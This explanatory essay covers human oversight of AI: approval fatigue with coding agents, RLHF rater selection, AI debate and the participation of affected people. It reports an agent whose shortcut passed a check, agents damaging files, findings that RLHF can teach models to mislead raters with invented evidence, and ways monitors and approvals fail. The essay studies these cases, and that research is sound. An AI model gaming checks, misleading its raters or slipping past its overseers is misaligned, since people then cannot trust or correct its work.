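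Three Mile Island is also one of the cases in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), in which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced that term. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that blaming an operator who had little control over a failure similarly protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

The idea does not excuse every overseer. A loan officer who ignored a plain warning that the income figure was out of date had the information and the power to act on it. To distinguish such cases from unfair blame, an investigator can record what each person blamed in the incident report saw on their screen, what they had permission to do, and how long they had. If the report blames the officer, but only the supplier could have added the figure's date to the screen, the officer is a crumple zone. The investigator can also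 check the contract between the bank and the supplier, which may shift liability for the system's errors to the bank in advance.

### When the user becomes the overseer

The loan officer's job is to check loans, but oversight of AI agents often falls to people who have some other job to do. An agent takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps and carries them out with other software, for example by editing files, sending email or spending money. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, and whoever is using the agent answers. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control".

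Passi and Singh (2026) dispute this in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society. They argue that users can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can observe what it is doing, and can control how it does it. In the systems they studied, builders had put most of their effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and requests for confirmation. These are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, but without that account users may not be able to tell when to pause the agent.

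Overseers usually have plenty of raw information. In one experiment that Passi and Singh describe, researchers asked a team of five agents a quiz question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to check how the agents reached their answer.

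Checking only the answer is quicker, but it can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to work out an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the agent's result fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the steps.

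In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who approves an agent's steps all day practises the underlying work less, loses track of what the agent is doing, and gets tired, all of which make the next approval less reliable. They add that developers may make this worse if they treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version. Tired people approve plans that are easy to skim, so training could produce agents that write plans that are easier to skim rather than better.

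Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and their claim is broader than the evidence they cite. Much of that evidence concerns people who used AI to write or solve problems and who may not have been overseeing anything. The training loop is a plausible danger that nobody has yet measured, but there are now good figures on the approvals themselves.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

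Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone does not show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different one.

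Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study to find out how many dangerous permission requests people catch. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

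Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the testers had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. Anthropic also does not report detrimental overrides, meaning how many safe commands the testers or the automated check refused. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that more motivated users could do several times better and still approve most dangerous commands.

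People describe their own habits more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention if people can tell from the request what it will do.

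*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to make a decision. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it can allow whatever the file contains. The reports come from people whose agents had caused trouble, so they don't measure how common such damage is.

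Experienced users are more likely to turn off approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes data from Anthropic in which new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But users could equally be turning off the requests because they are tired of them, and then interrupting more because there are more mistakes. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a count of the errors that users missed.

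### Approvals per hour

Whether a user could review every request properly depends partly on how much time the reviews would take. The minutes of review needed each hour equal the number of requests in that hour multiplied by the seconds needed to review each one, divided by 60.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or reject every action took 142.1 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per action, and allowed 40.3% of the excessive actions.

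People took eight seconds, which was often too short and only enough time to read a short description in plain English. The table adds two longer, illustrative times for a request that requires the user to open a file or trace what a command will do.

| Requests per hour | Review needed at 8 seconds each | At 30 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
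| 60 | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 360 | 48 minutes | 180 minutes | 720 minutes |

The last row represents a complaint by a developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed. The developer said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of being faster. At that rate, even an eight-second glance before each click would take up 48 minutes of every hour.

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate Anthropic report. If the tool asked for permission once a minute and each request needed 30 seconds of review, users would spend ten of those hours reviewing requests. An employer that expects careful approval has to plan for those hours or reduce the number of requests.

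### Limiting the caseload

Limits on caseload follow from this arithmetic. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and moving people between tasks. They would have the agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting all of it for review, so that reviewers make one larger decision instead of answering many small requests. They would also plant known errors in the agent's output and take reviewers off the task if they miss one.

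The test with 1,053 people suggests how much a limit on requests per session might help. If catch rates fall from 17% to 5% because people get tired, stopping them before the fiftieth request would keep the rate near 17%. They would catch about three times as many dangerous commands as they do at 5%, but still miss five out of six. The gain could be smaller, because people who got through 50 requests in a session may have been hasty from the start.

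Asking people less often did not make them more careful in Yan's experiment. One group began the day by setting rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could always allow such actions, never allow them, or have the assistant ask each time. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to an average of 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions when the assistant asked. Of the group's 245 excessive actions, 148 (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every request individually. Perhaps having set rules made participants feel protected. The group was also not a fully random sample, since Yan recruited extra people for it later. And a day of 18 requests is too short to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much limits would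 help people who face hundreds.

Too little work is a problem as well. Hallsworth distinguishes the exhaustion of checking too much from the inattention that sets in when there is almost nothing to find, and notes that one person can suffer both on the same day. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those with a lot of AI to oversee reported 12% more mental fatigue. He suggests limiting how many AI systems one person supervises at a time to reduce exhaustion, and having people regularly do the work themselves to counter inattention.

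How bearable a workload is depends on more than the number of cases. Faas and colleagues report that the eight statistics tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations found the load manageable but called the work boring and "like a chore". One said it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", since it did not seem to help students. A tool that let the tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting but did not resolve their doubt that the reviews mattered. Only the course's staff could have done that, by acting on the feedback and telling the tutors they had.

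### Protecting overrides and adding a second reviewer

A bank's policy can forbid managers from penalising an officer for an override with a documented reason, even if the loan later fails. The bank can also stop rewarding officers for the number of files they close. Passi and Singh want organisations to name the people who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, require it to redo the work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit from the output being approved.

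None of these papers tested whether such protection leads people to catch more errors. It would very likely lead to more overrides, including harmful ones. The bank therefore needs to protect the officer's freedom to disagree, but also track how those disagreements turn out and use the results to improve the system and the training rather than to punish individuals. A promise not to punish people is hard to keep. Mitchell and colleagues warn that collecting data on review times and overrides is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers can later use the data in performance reviews.

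A second reviewer can reduce detrimental overrides, depending on who makes the final decision. In the earlier example, the system is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, and overseers catch 40% of its errors and overturn 3% of its correct answers. Suppose the bank adds a second overseer with the same abilities, whose mistakes are independent of the first overseer's.

| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors remaining |
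|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One overseer | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Two overseers, either can override | 320 | 561 | 741 |
| Two overseers, both must agree to override | 80 | 9 | 429 |

Letting either officer override the system catches the most errors but gives the worst result overall. Requiring both to agree makes oversight helpful instead of harmful, because two people rarely overturn the same correct answer by chance. It also leaves 420 of the system's 500 errors in place, which would be unacceptable if those errors were wrongful arrests instead of refused loans. Requiring agreement need not double the work, since the second officer reviews only the 485 files where the first wants to overturn the system's decision. The bank should mix these with other files, or the second officer will know that a colleague objected to every one.

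Real reviewers are seldom independent. They have the same training and read the same screen, and the junior one may defer to the senior. When their mistakes overlap, two people who must agree will add more errors than the table shows. The second reviewer may also catch little that the first missed. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers caught only six that it had missed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

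### Designing for overseers who fail

All these remedies try to make the overseer more reliable. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how an institution can limit the damage. Democracies already do this with their officials by making them justify decisions, limiting their powers and terms of office, requiring some decisions to be collective, and letting courts review the results. Laux wants to apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI.

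At the bank, officers would document agreements as well as overrides, someone outside the lending department would review a sample of both, and nobody would check the same system indefinitely. These checks can protect the officer, because a written reason and an outside review make it easier to show that the fault was in the income data. But people at every layer also have limited time, and the outside review can become as much of a formality as the officer's. In 2020, an exam regulator with a board, an advisory group and a duty to answer to parliament had several of these safeguards and still issued grades that it expected to be unreliable for some students.

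### What oversight costs, and who should have to prove that it works

Managers object, with reason, that all this is expensive and slow. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 loan files takes 1,667 hours. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the officers catch 60% of its errors, the bank pays for about five and a half hours of checking per error caught. If a better system is wrong in only 0.5% of cases and the officers catch the same share, each error caught takes more than 55 hours. Hallsworth mentions the argument, from a related paper, that as AI becomes more accurate, paying someone to supervise it becomes more expensive, until a less accurate system may be the rational choice.

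Slower review can also harm people. A carpenter who waits three weeks for a careful review may lose the job they needed the van for. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted its auto mode, people who use it complete about 25% more pieces of work than those who don't, although keener programmers may simply be more likely to turn it on. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. An automated check now decides most requests that used to go to the user.

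Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. Worse, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets them and their suppliers shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green therefore proposes putting the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

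Under this rule, Ofqual would have had to explain in the spring of 2020 how anyone would correct an outlier's grade. Instead, it discovered a week before results day that nobody could. But the rule could also cause harmful delays. Exams were less than two months away when ministers cancelled them, and a full public review might have left students with no grades by August. Demanding proof also favours existing practice. Loan officers who decide alone make mistakes too, but no one has asked the bank to prove that they don't. A fair version of Green's test would compare the new arrangement with the old one and allow a limited trial to gather the evidence.

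Green wrote about governments, but the test applies equally well to companies. Anthropic partly met it by measuring how badly its users' approvals worked before replacing them. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, which relies on the kind of human review that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. People might do much better when they face only a few important requests, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

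## Choosing the people whose ratings train AI models

A loan officer corrects one decision at a time, but raters have a wider influence because developers use their judgments to train a model before it is deployed. Suppose the bank adds a chatbot that explains refusals to applicants such as the carpenter. The answers raters preferred when a developer trained the underlying language model will partly determine how frank the chatbot is and whether it mentions the income figure.

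### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual method of training AI models on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

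The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. If answers A and B have the scores rA and rB, the reward model predicts the raters' choice like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean a rater is as likely to choose A as B. A gap of 1 in A's favour means a 73% chance of choosing A, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

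Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted the language model to score higher. No person rated these answers during training. The training worked well by the contractors' own standard, since they preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

### What a pooled preference hides

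Suppose raters compare two ways for the bank's chatbot to explain a refusal. Answer A is short and friendly, while answer B lists every figure the scoring system used. Employees make up 60% of the raters and prefer A nine times in ten. The other 40% are self-employed, have irregular incomes, and prefer A two times in ten.

The pooled preference for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. To predict this, the reward model must score A higher than the alternative by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The gap is modest, but a model trained hard to maximise this score will give A to everyone, because A always scores higher.

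Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and in InstructGPT's training this penalty had a weight of 0.02. If a model starts out giving A and B equally often, the optimum at that weight is to give A over B at odds of exp(0.49/0.02), or tens of billions to one. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves the model toward it.

The table shows how often raters would get the answer they prefer under different policies.

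| What the chatbot gives | Employees | Self-employed | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| A or B at random, with A 62% of the time | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| A to employees, B to the self-employed | 90% | 80% | 86% |

A is the best single answer on average, but the self-employed reject it four times in five. The carpenter would get a friendly message without the income figure, so could not notice that the figure was a year old. The training data could have supported a better policy if the developer had recorded who preferred which answer, but the pooled figure is not enough because it would be the same if every rater leaned slightly towards A.

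The result also depends on whom the developer hires. If employees made up less than about 43% of the pool, the pooled preference would fall below half and the chatbot would give everyone B, even though no rater had changed their mind.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Most comparisons went to only one contractor each because of cost, which makes it hard to see where contractors disagree. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority when the text mainly affects that minority.

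### Who the raters have been

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing website Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree.

OpenAI chose the contractors for InstructGPT partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A different set of people with the same instructions might have produced a rather similar model, so the contractors'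 nationalities do not show that InstructGPT learned Filipino or Bangladeshi values.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a limited test of this with contractors who had not produced training data or gone through the screening. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. But they came from the same two suppliers, and raters could easily agree on preferring InstructGPT to a model that often ignored instructions. The researchers say they do not claim that they, their contractors or their customers are the right source of preferences. An earlier paper on the same method, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), reported that its raters were more likely to be White and American, and recommended including members of the groups a model will affect.

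Two public datasets have since recruited far more varied raters.

| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they came from | Mostly the Philippines, Bangladesh and the US, judging by 19 replies | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Amount of data | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 27,172 messages with rated answers | 233,319 comparisons |
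| Share not in English | Under 4% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | Usually one | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people talk with 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial topic, and rate the answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, since rankings based on 100 people were very noisy. Differences between people persisted even when they asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists. The sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

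Community Alignment came out of a finding that better recruitment isn't enough. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the five countries. Participants chose between AI-generated answers to everyday prompts, most of them curated by hand to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reason. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. By the researchers' measure, these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

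This matters for training because raters usually choose between answers that a model has written, so they cannot choose values that none of the answers reflect. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four answers produced in the usual way contained at least one that reflected traditional values. This rose to 60% when they asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". Training on the more varied answers shifted models towards whichever values the researchers selected, while training on the usual answers barely did.

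An AI judge, not people, picked the preferred answers in those training experiments, and it agreed with hand-labelled examples only 78% to 86% of the time. But the main point doesn't depend on the judge being perfect. If both of the chatbot's draft explanations leave out the income figure, raters can't ask for it, even if they are all self-employed.

Neither dataset shows who rates the models that companies now sell. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) lists data labour, the work of producing and labelling training data, among the subjects on which most or all developers were opaque. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the next edition, down from the year before. The score covers much more than raters, and part of the fall may be due to stricter criteria, since *The Foundation Model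 Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) notes that the new edition made several indicators harder to satisfy.

Ordinary users now supply ratings too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes it as a significant gain in diversity that OpenAI's users in 193 countries can give feedback. But users who rate answers may differ from those who don't. Without figures on who responds, outsiders can't tell whether this pool is more balanced than a group of 40 contractors.

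### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also write rules for how a model should behave and have an AI apply them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed, an AI compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, much as it would on human raters' choices.

This moves much of the judgment from the raters to the people who write the document. In the chatbot example, one sentence requiring the chatbot to list the figures behind a refusal would protect the self-employed, even though 62% of the pool's choices went the other way. The writers can just as easily overrule a majority that is right. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are at least more transparent than crowdworkers' choices, because the public can read and debate them. OpenAI makes a similar case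 for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it "a public reference point" that people can criticise.

But a person or an AI still has to interpret the principles. The Model Spec says that a model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", a phrase that OpenAI admits people could read in many ways. When an AI interprets the principles, its reading depends on its training, which probably included human ratings. Those raters therefore still have some influence, but it is harder to trace.

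OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested how far the public agrees with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on which opinions differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

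Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest because of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also lists the legitimacy of such a heavily automated process as a concern.

The 80% figure offers limited reassurance. As an average, it could mean that everyone disagrees with the document occasionally, or that a fifth of people disagree with it nearly always. Participants also had to read English, and they judged answers OpenAI had selected, without weighing one principle against another. The experiment led to changes, but the company chose both the questions and which answers to act on.

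Another experiment trained a model on principles from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and Siddarth, 2024) reports that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the developer's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process involved a kind of majority rule, since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. A public constitution can therefore repeat the problem of the 62%, although people in the minority can at least read the rules they object to.

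### Raters who cannot fully check the work

Training AI models on human ratings assumes that raters can recognise the better answer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, doubted this and called for experiments on the raters. Raters lack specialist knowledge, tire of long arguments and have biases, and a system that learns from their approval has no separate standard of truth. As systems improve, they may give wrong answers that sound plausible enough for raters to miss the errors. Irving and Askell argued that machine-learning researchers could not fix this problem alone because it depends on human psychology.

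Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported evidence that training a model on human ratings (RLHF) makes its mistakes harder for people to catch. People had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was correct. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, though its accuracy had barely changed. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. People given ten minutes to check computer programs also made more mistakes when the model that wrote them had been through RLHF.

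These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that may have made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems. The programming experiment was also less connected to human raters than the original paper's title suggests, because the original researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests as a substitute for human judgment. The danger is real, but the 24-point rise is not a reliable measure of its size.

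### Human judges of AI debates

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which argued better. If it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one, a judge could recognise a correct answer they would never have found alone. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability reach better conclusions, while debaters would learn to exploit the biases of judges below it. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", and suggested that people play the debaters until AI was good enough to take over.

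In one of the researchers' own informal trials, computer scientists argued about a technical question in front of a lay judge, who misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next trial, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with a total of 507 participants, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical developments that few people know much about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

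Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the group that heard AI advisers argue both sides. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was wrong half the time, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This suggests that hearing both sides helps, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain could be a return towards 50%. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, and a nine-point gap in final accuracy between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser.

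Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts. When votes were weighted by confidence, groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with others did not improve accuracy further. The mathematics of voting fits the idea of a threshold, because combining independent votes helps only if each person is right more than half the time. If three people make independent mistakes and are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right 61% of the time, but if each is right only 41.3% of the time, the majority is right 37% of the time. Enlarging a panel is therefore a poor way to correct a misconception that its judges share.

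Debate helped some AI judges and not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. Both were far more accurate than the human judges, even before reading a debate. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people scored 78.5% after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. If accuracy were all that mattered, a developer might drop the human judges.

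There are still reasons to keep human raters. An AI judge may share the debaters' mistakes, particularly if the judge and debaters learned from similar data. AI judges can also conform to one another. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges that alone held the right answer abandoned it more often than judges that alone held the wrong answer corrected it. Panels that mixed different models showed the reverse. Many of the questions raters answer also have no correct answer, so an AI can't be more accurate than a person on them.

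### Representative or expert raters

The case for representative raters is strongest for such questions. Kirk and colleagues drew random panels of 10 to 100 people, let each panel choose its favourite of the 21 models, and calculated how well that choice would suit everyone else. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average than mixed panels did, but their choices left non-white people worse off, which a developer checking only the average would have missed.

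Choosing representative raters has limits. In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four on offer, so any single model disappoints many people. Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that harm them, such as a chatbot that seems human. Representative raters can also be wrong about facts. If most of them believe that checking their own credit score lowers it, a chatbot trained to please them may repeat the mistake to customers.

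Experts are better able to catch that kind of error, provided they know more about the question and have time to check. A small team is also easier to instruct, which is one reason OpenAI kept its pool to about 40 people. But expertise in lending doesn't settle how blunt a refusal should be or what cut-off score the bank should use. A developer that selects raters who agree with it, as OpenAI did, risks mistaking a difference in values for a lack of skill. On some tasks, the system is also now more accurate than the best experts.

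A developer can avoid much of the conflict by asking the two groups different questions. For the bank's chatbot, lending specialists could check whether each explanation states the right figures and the real reason for the refusal. Customers, including self-employed people and people the bank has refused, could then choose among the explanations that pass. The developer would need to record each group's choices separately and have several people judge the same prompt. On a fixed budget, using ten raters per prompt instead of one cuts the number of prompts to a tenth, so it makes sense to reserve several raters for subjects on which people are likely to disagree.

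Separate records would let the bank give employees the short answer and the self-employed the full list of figures. This approach suits differences in style, but it works less well for political questions, where giving each group the answer it prefers could mean telling people what they already believe. It also fails when the answer affects someone other than the person asking. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to word an eviction notice, a rater who imagines being the landlord has no reason to consider the tenant's interests.

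## Giving affected people a say

A loan officer can check every figure in the carpenter's file, find no mistakes and still miss what is wrong with the refusal. Suppose the scoring system treats a month without income as a warning sign, and the file correctly shows three such months. The carpenter knows that customers pay when a job is finished, so a month without income is weak evidence of whether a builder can repay a loan. An officer who has always drawn a salary may not think of this.

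The carpenter's knowledge could make the bank's checks more accurate, and so could the knowledge of an officer who had once worked in construction. But that knowledge would not give the officer standing to decide how many sound applicants the bank may turn away. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system rather than the people the decision affects.

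### Five forms of participation

| Form | What it can catch that an internal overseer may not | What it requires of affected people |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system was used, with its reasons | Facts that only the person knows are wrong | A letter in a language they read, and time to study it |
| A right to contest the decision and be heard by a person | Circumstances the file has no field for | Documents, time off work, perhaps a lawyer, and confidence that complaining will not make things worse |
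| Consultation on the criteria | Rules that do harm even when staff apply them correctly | Meetings at hours they can attend, interpreters, pay, and a plain account of the options |
| Seats on a review body | Patterns across many complaints, including ones staff would rather not raise | Months of work, pay, access to records and protection from retaliation |
| A veto | Harms the organisation knows about and would accept | An organisation that can decide for the group, with its own money and advisers |

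Each form gives people more power over the system as a whole than the one before it. But in a single case, a right to contest may help more than a seat on a committee, because it can get the carpenter the loan.

Notifying people is the easiest way to give them a say, and the other ways depend on it. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of many kinds of high-risk system to tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A letter saying only that a system had assessed the application would not have helped the carpenter, who needed to see the income figure and its year.

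Few people use a right to contest decisions. According to the American health policy organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to approve treatment in 2023, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals appealed. So appeals changed about ten of every 100 refusals. People probably appeal when a refusal is clearly wrong, so the 88 that nobody appealed were presumably sounder on average. But if even a fifth of those were wrong, nearly 18 wrong refusals stood. A bank that takes a low number of appeals as a sign of satisfied customers could likewise be overlooking wrong decisions.

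The effort involved explains some of this. The abstract of a talk at DWeb Camp (2026) describes a right to contest that takes "a form, a printer, a notary, and two weeks you don't have". Fear is another reason, since a carpenter who depends on an overdraft from the same bank may not want to be known there as a difficult customer.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for those with the lowest. It pays in advance and settles the amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, began using a risk classification model to select applications for checking. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and scored each new one on several dozen indicators.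 One indicator was citizenship, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens got higher scores. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the parents with the highest scores and passed their files to a civil servant.

These civil servants were the human overseers, and they could label a parent a fraudster but could not see why the model had given the parent a high score. Their employer also had a motive to find fraud. It had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments, according to the House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020).

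Parents also came under suspicion in ways that switching off the model would not have prevented. When a special anti-fraud team suspected a childcare agency, the office could stop the payments of every parent who used it. Officials assumed, without any data, that 80% of these parents were in the wrong. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the office stopped payments to 232 families in 2014, and investigators found no evidence of fraud at the agency. Amnesty International reports that suspicions about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

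The office's "all or nothing" rule caused much of the harm. Suppose a year's childcare cost €20,000 and the state covered 96%, leaving the parents to pay €800. If they paid only €700, the office reclaimed the whole allowance of €19,200 instead of the missing €100. It could do the same over a missing signature. A family entitled to only a third of the cost would have owed about €6,700 for the same €100 shortfall, so the rule hit the poorest parents hardest.

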